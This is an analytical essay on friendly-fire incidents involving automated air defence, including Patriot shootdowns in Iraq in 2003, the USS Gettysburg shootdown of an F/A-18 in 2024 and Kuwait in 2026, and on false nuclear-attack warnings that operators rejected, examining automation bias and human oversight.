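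Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala, on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Intelligence briefings had predicted missile attacks with chemical warheads there. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays Central Command's account of what followed. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it, and each report made the other units more confident in the identification.

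That confidence was misplaced because the batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so whatever caused one to misidentify an aircraft could easily cause the other to do the same.

The accounts differ on whether anyone ordered the missiles to be fired. The Washington Post says the command centre ordered the launch. NBC News quotes Central Command's summary, which says that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", that two interceptors then left, and that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status. In Hawley's version, the tactical director at the centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready", but only wanted to prepare. The director either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

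*Blue On Blue* (Riggs 2004), a Dallas television investigation that relied partly on unnamed sources, had already described much the same sequence, in which an order to bring up the launchers led to an automated launch. Hawley's version is the most convincing because it agrees with Riggs's and with the words that NBC quotes. If it is right, human authorisation failed because the director did not know that the order would cause the system to fire. The director therefore did not understand the order as either approving the shot or failing to veto it.

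The crew had one more chance to prevent the shootdown. Riggs reports that the soldiers could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check. After that, the crew could only abort them. White radioed that he could see two launches, and the interceptors destroyed his aircraft less than 10 seconds later, according to his father, who had spoken to Navy officials.

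An Army board nevertheless recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, and the timing supports him, since a person who has just heard two batteries confirm a missile is unlikely to reverse that judgement within ten seconds. Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the Army seems not to have followed the board's recommendation.

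Accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command says that the operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile. In 2017, Hawley wrote that electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track at a position where there was nothing. The newer PAC-3 interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears its target, and in his account the seeker found the F/A-18 instead. His 2007 study had described the aircraft as misclassified, so he either learned more later or had simplified the earlier account.

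The remedy depends on which error occurred. If the system misclassified the aircraft, a reliable IFF reply might have saved White. If it fired at a phantom, IFF could not have helped much, since there was no transponder at the phantom's position, and the useful check would have been whether any other type of sensor could detect a missile. Investigators may never determine which happened because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

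### Crews that did not fire

Riggs also describes crews in the same battalion who rejected the system's reports. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's display changed the symbol for White's companion aircraft from an unknown track to a ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers examined the flight data first and did not fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and was authorised to shoot, but its crew no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

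These cases rest on unnamed Army sources. If they are accurate, they show that an ordinary crew could catch the error when it had time to check the track's speed or a recent reason to doubt the label. White's case may have been harder, because Alpha Battery was further to the rear and had longer to think, and the crew that ignored 15 apparent missiles had learned to distrust the system the day before. But a crew that distrusts the system may also ignore a real missile.

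Patriot units could have learned to distrust missile tracks much earlier. Before the invasion, a battery in Jordan had seen false ones, but an internal Army report later found that nobody had told Patriot units in Kuwait. Riggs's team was travelling with the battalion there when it saw a contractor's employee burst into the operations centre and shout at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers then said they had nearly shot down an F/A-18. One officer wrote daily reports about the false tracks. The contractor's trainer could not reproduce them, so soldiers had to learn to recognise them on duty.

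In one incident in the opposite direction, on 24 March, a US F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar that he believed had targeted his aircraft, NBC News reports. The missile damaged the radar but hurt no one. The Defense Science Board says that the pilot's side mistook the battery for an enemy missile system. Neither aircrews nor Patriot crews had a reliable way to show each other that they were friendly.

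### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

From August 2003 to June 2004, a Defense Science Board task force studied Patriot's record. Its first criticism was that Mode IV, the encrypted form of IFF, had performed very poorly. The problem had been apparent in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It wanted Mode IV repaired and extra protection added, such as safe return corridors.

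The second shortfall was that Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships shared information poorly. People assumed that these systems routinely exchanged data and matched tracks, but the links and software for this did not exist. A battery could therefore be "very much alone", with only a weak connection even to its own battalion. This criticism fits the Tornado case well. The F/A-18 case suggests that better communication has limits as a remedy, since two batteries and a command centre that did communicate persuaded each other of the same mistake.

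Third, the task force found that Patriot's software, displays and procedures were poorly suited to this war. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust the software. That would make sense under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The task force called for more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training. In unclassified extracts from its classified report, quoted by Hawley, it also said crews should train on confusing scenarios with surprises they had not been briefed on.

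Despite these faults, the task force judged the missile defence a "substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The task force counted eight certain successes and one probable, and no missile caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. These missiles were easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991 because they were slower and did not break up in flight, although their short range left crews little time. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds that Patriots did not fire at another six missiles because of where those missiles were predicted to land. The automatic protocol performed well at the job the Army had adopted it for, and any change to protect friendly aircraft would have to preserve that performance.

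### Hawley's explanation of the two shootdowns

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked for help with a problem he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried that operators were not alert, did not take in what their displays showed, and trusted the automation absolutely. Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing experts and watching crews train. The work became known as the Patriot Vigilance project.

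In the team's causal model, the problem began years before the war, when designers automated most of an engagement and left operators to handle whatever the system could not. The designers had not worked out what those tasks were, whether a person could perform them, or how to train someone for them. As engineers added more automation over 25 years, the operator's job changed from working the controls to supervising a machine, but the Army continued to select and train people for the old job.

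The problem was worse because the developers did not fully fix the classification faults that tests had revealed, and crews did not learn of them. The apparent success of 1991 had also encouraged a culture of unquestioning trust in the system. Even a crew that knew the console well might therefore not know that a missile symbol could be an aircraft.

Training and staffing then removed the remaining safeguards. Crews passed their evaluations by performing fixed drills correctly, so they came to believe they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at the battery and in the battalion's command centre. Hawley argues that, by the time the war began, these conditions had made crews prone to automation bias. They would accept the machine's recommendation because their preparation had given them no reason or method to question it.

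Hawley presents the model as a broad conceptual account rather than a reconstruction of each operator's actions. It explains why such errors were likely, but not why these two happened when they did. It also cannot show how much each cause contributed, or whether a better-trained crew would have held fire in the same few seconds.

Some support comes from a paper Hawley wrote in 1992, which warned the Army about relying on automatic mode. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. But Hawley himself is the source for that remark, and the paper was not published until 2005. He also acknowledges that predicting that a type of error will eventually occur is much easier than predicting how often.

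### Why Hawley does not blame the operators

Hawley's main reason is that the crews did what the Army had taught and rewarded. A soldier who fired quickly at a missile symbol was following the training, the firing doctrine and, in the Tornado's case, the rules of engagement. Punishing that soldier would leave the next crew with the same software, training and personnel policy.

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the Tornado shootdown, takes a similar approach. It uses the engineer Nancy Leveson's method, which treats an accident as a failure to control how the parts of a system interact, and asks why each decision made sense to the person who made it. Under this method, an accident can happen even if no individual part has failed. The F/A-18 shootdown comes close to that description. White's death resulted from the combination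 of a standby order that kept the launchers from firing, an automatic mode that fired when it was supposed to, and an instruction from the tactical director that was sensible for a crew that wanted to prepare.

Against this view, Alpha Battery's officers had similar equipment and training and still chose to wait, so individual judgement evidently made some difference. But the officers also had more time, and an army cannot rely on its crews to disobey an order to launch. It would do better to show every crew the speed reading that Alpha Battery's officers stopped to examine, at a point where they have to look at it.

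### What changed after 2003

After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force's first change was to withdraw the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and require its own controllers to authorise each engagement. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the delay harmed nobody. The Air Force still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

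The RAF board asked for research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail, and for closer co-ordination between airspace planners and those who ran operations. A senior RAF commander also called for every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and for a cockpit warning that worked in every type of IFF failure. The check and the warning would have helped the Tornado's crew discover the fault before anyone else did.

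Hawley's team recommended that the Army reconsider the division of work between operators and automation, and develop much more expert crews. The Army responded with new software and a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion's command post. Two people in a van had previously controlled the firing, but a larger team at the center, with a better view of the air battle, would now take engagement decisions. This team might have the outside information that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had lacked, provided it could decide in time.

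In a 2006 test of the new software and the new centre, the test unit attended its training events but did not reach the required standard. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Test staff changed some scenarios to work around the crews' weaknesses, so the results could not show whether the software, the centre or the soldiers were at fault. Army evaluators concluded that the current training standard did not fully prepare operators for the upgraded system. According to Hawley, who took part in the evaluation and whose own recommendations were at stake, the formal request to release the software mostly ignored these problems.

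In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley considered the most important change to be the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right. He reported that more people now oversaw engagement decisions, and that trainees learned to question the system's classification and practised cases like those of 2003. But the Army had not made training substantially longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. Errors like those in Iraq continued to occur in software tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone at the console has the authority to intervene.

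### The case for automatic fire

Hawley would keep automatic mode. When many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on approving each shot may be overwhelmed, and crews can trust automation too little as well as too much. At 10 seconds per track, the shortest time in Bertuccelli's timetable, a crew could check six tracks a minute. If 20 missiles arrived in that minute, the crew could not check 14 of them in time. The Defense Science Board expected later wars to be harder than Iraq, with simultaneous missile and aircraft attacks, but concluded that operators would need more control over the system's major actions.

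Automating fire against ballistic missiles and requiring approval for everything else is a possible compromise, but it protects aircraft only if the system can tell them from missiles. Judging by Hawley's wording, the batteries that night were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles only, but the system misclassified the friendly F/A-18 as one.

It would be safer for a commander to keep the batteries in semi-automatic mode while many aircraft are returning, and switch to automatic when a different kind of sensor outside Patriot, such as a satellite, detects a missile launch. In a real salvo, the crew would lose only the time it takes to receive the warning and change mode. If a single missile symbol appeared without such a warning, a person could check its speed before the battery fired. Friendly aircraft would still be at risk during a real attack. The approach would also depend on communications,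 which failed at the battery that shot down the Tornado, so commanders would need a rule for units that have lost contact.

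## Friendly fighters shot down over the Red Sea in 2024 and Kuwait in 2026

In two cases after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, people seem to have caused the misidentification more than software did. On the night of 21 December 2024, the US cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and destroyed one. On 2 March 2026, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait, probably because a Kuwaiti fighter pilot mistook them for Iranian aircraft. All eight aircrew who ejected survived.

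### The night of 21 December 2024

The Gettysburg, an Aegis ship like the Vincennes, led air defence for the carrier's strike group. The group had entered the Red Sea a week earlier to protect shipping from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. On the 21st the group carried out its first strike on the Houthis, who responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crews expected.

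The Navy published a redacted 152-page investigation in December 2025. The timeline below combines two accounts of it, Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and Indian Air Force officer Shukla's *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:49 to 17:11 | Fighters take off to defend the group, followed by an E-2D radar aircraft |
| 18:15 | Gettysburg loses Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share tracks, for almost three hours |
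| 18:17 | The strike aircraft take off |
| 20:03 | They release their weapons. The E-2D tracks eight more threats, and commanders reassign some jets to air defence |
| 21:09 | Two ships each fire at an incoming missile |
| 21:51 | The last strike aircraft lands |
| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two approaching tracks |
| 23:24 | The ship announces an engagement by radio and fires. A second missile follows about 40 seconds later |
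| 23:25 | The strike group's lawyer sees friendly symbols on a supposed cruise missile, and someone radios "Stop shooting at us" |

The two accounts differ by about a minute on the time of the launches, which Air Force Times puts between 23:25 and 23:26. It is therefore unclear whether the radio call came before or after the second missile.

The reassignment at about 20:00 changed which aircraft would still be flying at 23:00. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that the change surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. His crew had understood little of the original plan either. According to Shukla, they had only a few printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defensive fighters and the ranges at which ships and fighters would hand targets to each other. Aircrew who attended the rehearsal could not recall anyone there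 from the ship's air defence staff.

After the strike aircraft landed, two fighter patrols, the refuelling jets and the E-2D were still in the air. Observers on Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft was back on the carrier. Someone who knew about the strike but not the later changes could easily have made that mistake, although no public account explains how the belief began.

The jet that Gettysburg shot down had been refuelling other aircraft. It was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The second jet was five nautical miles behind, at 5,000 feet. Both appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The group had shot down two such missiles and two attack drones that night, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings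 Released (Updated)*. The crew also believed that no friendly aircraft were still in the air, so they had little reason to think two objects descending towards the carrier were harmless.

### Faults in the equipment

Three systems could have shown that the jets were friendly, and all three had known problems. IFF should have received a coded reply from each aircraft. Link 16 should have carried each jet's own report of its position and identity. Cooperative Engagement Capability combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into one picture.

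Shukla reports that the ship's log for the week before the shootdown recorded an average of 11 IFF failures a day. Five more occurred in the last five hours, and each time the crew reset the equipment without telling the strike group, whose standing orders required working IFF on every US ship. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of symptoms: old replies stayed on the screen, encrypted replies did not appear, and the computer failed to match replies with tracks from the combined radar picture.

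These faults were more dangerous than the one on the RAF Tornado in 2003. A broken transponder prevents one aircraft from identifying itself, but a fault in the ship's own receiver or software can prevent the ship from identifying any friendly aircraft nearby. A crew that knows about the fault can stop treating a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft is hostile. On Gettysburg, a new watch had taken over the combat information center, the room where the crew runs the battle, while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know IFF was malfunctioning.

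The E-2D's radar also had a fault, and Gettysburg had reduced the coverage of its main radar so that a helicopter could land. TWZ reports that the reduction lasted until shortly before the ship fired. The crew may therefore have seen two new tracks close to the carrier without the long flight history that would have shown that they were returning jets.

The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. This claim is hard to reconcile with the article's own list of radar and IFF malfunctions, or with the investigators' reference to the "deficient condition" of the ship's identification systems. However, the faults explain only part of the error, because they left the tracks unidentified and people then decided that the tracks were missiles.

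Kevin Eyer, a retired captain of three Aegis cruisers, made more specific claims in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an essay Station HYPO published before the Navy released its findings. He wrote that one operator had received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage. He also claimed that the Aegis software sometimes delayed IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic warfare reports, and that nobody had warned the ship. Eyer relied on unnamed sources, and neither claim appears in published accounts of the investigation. Navy officials later confirmed an IFF software problem on Aegis ships in general, which makes the second claim more plausible but does not confirm its details.

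### The captain's decision

Investigators put most of the blame on the captain. They found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it.

Shukla describes the engagement as a self-defence decision involving the officer in charge of air defence, the tactical action officer and the captain. Published accounts do not give the engagement mode Aegis was in. But the investigators consistently treat the shots as the captain's decision, and the ship announced the engagement before firing, so the system is unlikely to have fired by itself.

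The captain had perhaps a minute between detection and launch, which was enough time to ask the carrier whether it had aircraft on approach. The carrier's controllers were already in contact with the first jet, and their answer would not have depended on the cruiser's IFF, Link 16 or radar. The first jet's speed might also have been a clue, since 300 knots (about 155 metres a second) is slow for an anti-ship cruise missile. Public accounts do not cover what speed the consoles showed or whether anyone looked at it.

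The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown the operators that the jets were friendly, but does not list them, so it is difficult to judge how obvious the mistake was. Investigators who know the jets were friendly may also find the clues easier to see than the crew did.

The crew also endangered a third aircraft, a helicopter that was still approaching the deck when the ship fired the first missile. Nobody had warned its pilots, and Shukla writes that the flash flooded their night-vision goggles. The ship waved them off to one side, then fired the second missile with the helicopter still close by.

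### Almost five minutes without an order

The strike group operated under what the US Navy calls command by negation, in which a subordinate may act within the commander's intent unless a superior objects, so silence counts as approval. Gettysburg announced its engagement on the radio, heard no objection and fired.

The admiral could use that veto himself or leave it to the battle watch captain, the officer who monitored the fight for him. The Navy has a code word, "bittersweet", for suspected friendly fire. But according to Air Force Times, the investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. During that time, word was already spreading that the ship might be shooting at friendly aircraft. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard.

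An immediate order might have saved the second jet, because the two launches were about 40 seconds apart. For most of the five minutes, an order would have come too late to help the two aircraft already under fire. But the ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet, whose crew depended on someone to intervene. Nobody has publicly explained why the ship did not fire at it.

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports a finding that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. This is a demanding standard, because he or his staff would have had 40 seconds to realise that the first target was friendly, connect it with the second track and get an order through on a busy radio circuit. The failure to act in the following four minutes is much harder to excuse.

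Shukla concludes that command by negation suits a force whose systems all work, and that the known IFF and data link faults called for tighter central control. The faults did make the crew's judgement on the cruiser less reliable, but requiring approval from the carrier for every shot could have been disastrous if the staff had been as slow to answer as they were to intervene. A cruise missile at 250 metres a second travels 75 kilometres in five minutes. Requiring approval only for tracks near the carrier's landing path would have been more practical, because the approach controllers could check those within seconds. Even there, the captain would have needed permission to fire without waiting for an answer if a track was clearly a missile.

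Coordination was harder because an officer on the Truman controlled the fighters while the Gettysburg's crew controlled the missiles. Neither crew alone knew both where the friendly aircraft were and what the Gettysburg was about to shoot. The two crews had also had little practice together. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and before the deployment the Navy had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days because it lacked a refuelling ship. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk created by the group's faulty equipment and lack of proficiency.

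### Forceful backup

In the US Navy, forceful backup is the duty to challenge a colleague or superior who is about to make a mistake, and to persist until that person deals with the objection. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, too little joint training, and poor cohesion across the group. Task & Purpose quotes the finding that sailors on watch across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident".

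Forceful backup does not delay the shot as an approval gate does, so it works only if a person notices the error, speaks up and gets the captain's attention. On the Vincennes, it would have required the officer who warned of a possible commercial aircraft to persist until the captain gave a reason for rejecting the warning. In Eyer's unconfirmed account of a similar failure in 2024, a woman on the Truman announced over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but she was not persistent or forceful enough for the ship's crew to take notice.

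The new watch on Gettysburg had no reason to warn the captain that IFF was unreliable, because nobody had told them that the earlier watch had been resetting it. The carrier's controllers knew about the jets, but the people about to fire did not. The investigators' finding therefore fits the strike group as a whole better than each person in the room. A clear warning at the shift change would have made it easier for a junior operator to question the shot.

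Reliance on the equipment may also have discouraged questions. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators criticised crew members at all levels for trusting the ship's technology too much and failing to raise concerns. Air Force Times quotes the investigators as citing an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. This was a kind of automation bias that could occur without the system recommending that the crew fire. If the crew trusted the IFF display, an empty space beside a track was enough to mislead them.

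### The redactions and the $55 million

The Navy removed the names of those responsible, any punishments and many of the conclusions from the public version. Captain Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times writes that the Navy relieved him of command, a phrase that can mean dismissal or a routine handover. The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour. The public record does not establish whether he lost his post because of the shootdown.

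Published accounts also do not report who first called the tracks missiles, or whether anyone in the room objected. It is also unclear whether someone on Gettysburg aborted the second missile, which would have been a successful human intervention. The Washington Times says that the missile "deactivated before impact", and the jet's crew saw its motor burn out before it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and exploded in the water, but no public account says that anyone aborted it.

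TWZ reports that, at the Navy's briefing on the investigation, a senior officer said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct deficiencies in the Aegis weapon system. Another official said the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", not only cruisers, and that the Navy had worked to get the software fixed. The money therefore probably paid for at least some IFF corrections. The Navy's press release does not mention the sum, and no published breakdown shows how much went to IFF, what other faults the money covered or whether every ship has the new software.

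The officials also announced 15 training initiatives. Training could address the failure to challenge the captain, which a software update would not.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The three F-15Es went down at about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran. US Central Command said the same day that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

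The term "air defenses" can include fighters as well as missiles fired from the ground. The next day, unnamed people familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*) that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. Central Command declined to comment. The Wall Street Journal later cited sources who said that a single F/A-18 had shot down all three F-15s, but *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) describes that claim as uncorroborated.

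The physical evidence gives some support to the theory that an F/A-18 was responsible, but does not prove it. Videos appear to show one F-15E spiralling down with fire at its tail and both vertical fins missing. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested a shot from behind, probably with a heat-seeking missile with a fairly small warhead. He had not examined the wreckage, however, and short-range missiles fired from the ground can also seek heat.

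If a fighter did shoot down the F-15Es, a person almost certainly made the final misidentification, because a fighter pilot selects a target and fires at it. The pilot would normally have interrogated the aircraft by IFF and, if they did not answer, approached to look at them. The former pilot thought that an F-15E was hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft, and that even a silent transponder would not have justified an attack without some sign of hostile intent. Public accounts do not say whether the F-15Es were transmitting IFF, what the Kuwaiti pilot could see, or whether a ground controller had already labelled them hostile, in which case the pilot may have been confirming the controller's error.

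The Kuwaitis had reason to expect an attack. An Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers at the port of Shuaiba the day before. In June, three masked men on Iranian state television said that they had flown two F-5 fighters to bomb Camp Buehring, a US base in northern Kuwait, and that the raid had so confused the Kuwaitis that one of their pilots shot down the F-15s. Central Command's mention of Iranian aircraft makes the story somewhat plausible, but Iran had an obvious interest in claiming credit. The dates also fit poorly, because Binnie reports that the men placed their raid on the second day of the war, and the F-15s went down on the morning of the third, Kuwaiti time. US dates could explain the difference, since it was still 1 March in Washington.

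Central Command promised more information when it became available. No published investigation has been found, so the account that blames a Kuwaiti pilot still rests mainly on unnamed sources.

### Several shots based on one belief

A separate human decision for each shot adds little protection if the same false belief determines them all, just as a second approving officer adds little when both officers see the same data. The second decision on Gettysburg came 40 seconds after the first and seems to have rested on the same belief that no friendly aircraft were in the air. The first launch may have made the second easier, because the crew had already treated one of two similar tracks as a missile. If one pilot did fire at all three F-15Es over Kuwait, he probably assumed the other two were Iranian once he had identified the first as Iranian, so he may have judged their identity only once.

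Automatic fire might not have been worse than human authorisation on Gettysburg. The hypothetical rule that matched the damaged fighter had a minimum speed of 200 metres a second, so it would have excluded the first F/A-18, which was flying at 155. But a crew that also had to stop slow attack drones might have set a much lower minimum. Gettysburg's crew could have applied the same speed test, but only if someone had thought to check the track's speed.

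## False nuclear warnings that people did not act on

The Navy investigated the Gettysburg because the ship had shot down a friendly jet. When a crew correctly rejects a false label, usually nobody investigates. Suppose that air defence systems mislabel 1,000 friendly aircraft and operators catch 998 of the errors. The accident files will contain only the two errors they missed. Investigations of shootdowns can therefore explain how human checks fail, but they cannot show how often this happens.

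Near misses help to correct this bias, and some of the best documented are false warnings of nuclear attack. In November 1979 and June 1980, American computers reported Soviet missiles that did not exist. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported American missiles, and in January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack. Nobody launched a weapon in response to any of these warnings.

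### How American officers checked an alarm

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the American system worked. Hart and Goldwater, both US senators, had investigated the alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Satellites looked for the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars later looked for the missile itself. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physics, so the same natural event is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, but one from a submarine could arrive much sooner and destroy command posts before the other missiles landed.

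The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent its results to three other command posts. One belonged to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The others were at the Pentagon and at a backup site in Maryland. The satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to all four posts, so officers could compare NORAD's results with the sensor data.

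An alarm could lead to three levels of conference call. Duty officers held the first, called a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers. A missile attack conference would have added the President. In the 18 months to the end of June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four threat assessment conferences took place in that period, and no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

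### The test attack of November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at several command posts showed a massive Soviet attack, according to *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* by Forden, an arms expert at MIT. A simulated attack had entered the live warning system. Forden repeats the common explanation that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which introduces a set of declassified documents, calls that a distortion. It says that software for testing NORAD's computers crossed into the live display for reasons nobody could explain, and that NORAD's commander later admitted the exact failure could not be replicated.

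In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), a critic of US nuclear policy writes that the simulated attack looked convincing because its pattern matched an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memorandum attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a note by a White House military aide. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that sensor data contradicted the warning. The satellites were working normally but had detected no launches, and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles shown on NORAD's display. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alert.

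At least ten fighters nevertheless took off, as did the President's emergency command aircraft, without the President on board. Wright says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown's account is probably more reliable because he wrote within days and had access to the military's records, although he also wanted to reassure Congress and allies. Forden's milder claim that missile launch centres received a preliminary warning is compatible with Brown's account.

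### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Officers there called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles from the Soviet Union, and the Pentagon's display later showed an attack too.

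Hart and Goldwater traced the false numbers to a message that NORAD sent continuously to test its communication lines. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip replaced some zeros with 2s at random, so screens showed 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, and its staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

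Officers at all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible sequence, and different posts were seeing different attacks. But the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, shows that the incident took 32 minutes to close. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under standing procedure, Pacific Command responded to the conference by preparing its airborne command post for take-off. According to Hart and Goldwater, the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

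Engineers installed a software check to catch the error. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, false data went out again, the check missed it, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been under orders to alert the crews at any sign of an attack, but after this normally had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data first. According to a command history published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also barred any movement of forces unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. These changes put a human check before the first preparatory step, in addition to the one before a launch.

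One of these alarms apparently almost reached the President. Robert Gates, a former White House aide and later defence secretary, wrote in a memoir that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. and reported 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) dates the call to November 1979, as Gates does, but that month's alarm came later in the morning. A later version of the same article, *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019), dates it to June 1980, which fits a 3 a.m. call better. If the June date is right, Brzezinski may still have believed an attack was under way after the duty officers had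 dismissed it.

### Sunlight on clouds in September 1983

Soviet early-warning satellites watched the edge of the Earth from a high orbit, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. The designers chose this view partly to reduce false alarms from clouds and snow. Forden writes that shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected unusually strong sunlight towards the satellite. The system, which had entered service the year before, reported several missile launches.

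Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that monitored the satellites. His account comes from press interviews he gave years later. He said he refused to pass the alert to his superiors because nobody would start a war with only five missiles. According to Inter Press Service, he also later said he had defied protocol.

Petrov probably had no second sensor to consult in the first minutes. Ground radars cannot detect a distant missile until it has risen above the horizon, so the lack of a radar detection at that stage would have been weak evidence of a false alarm. He had to judge from the odd pattern of the reported attack and his doubts about the new warning system. Forden mentions no preparatory steps by Soviet forces.

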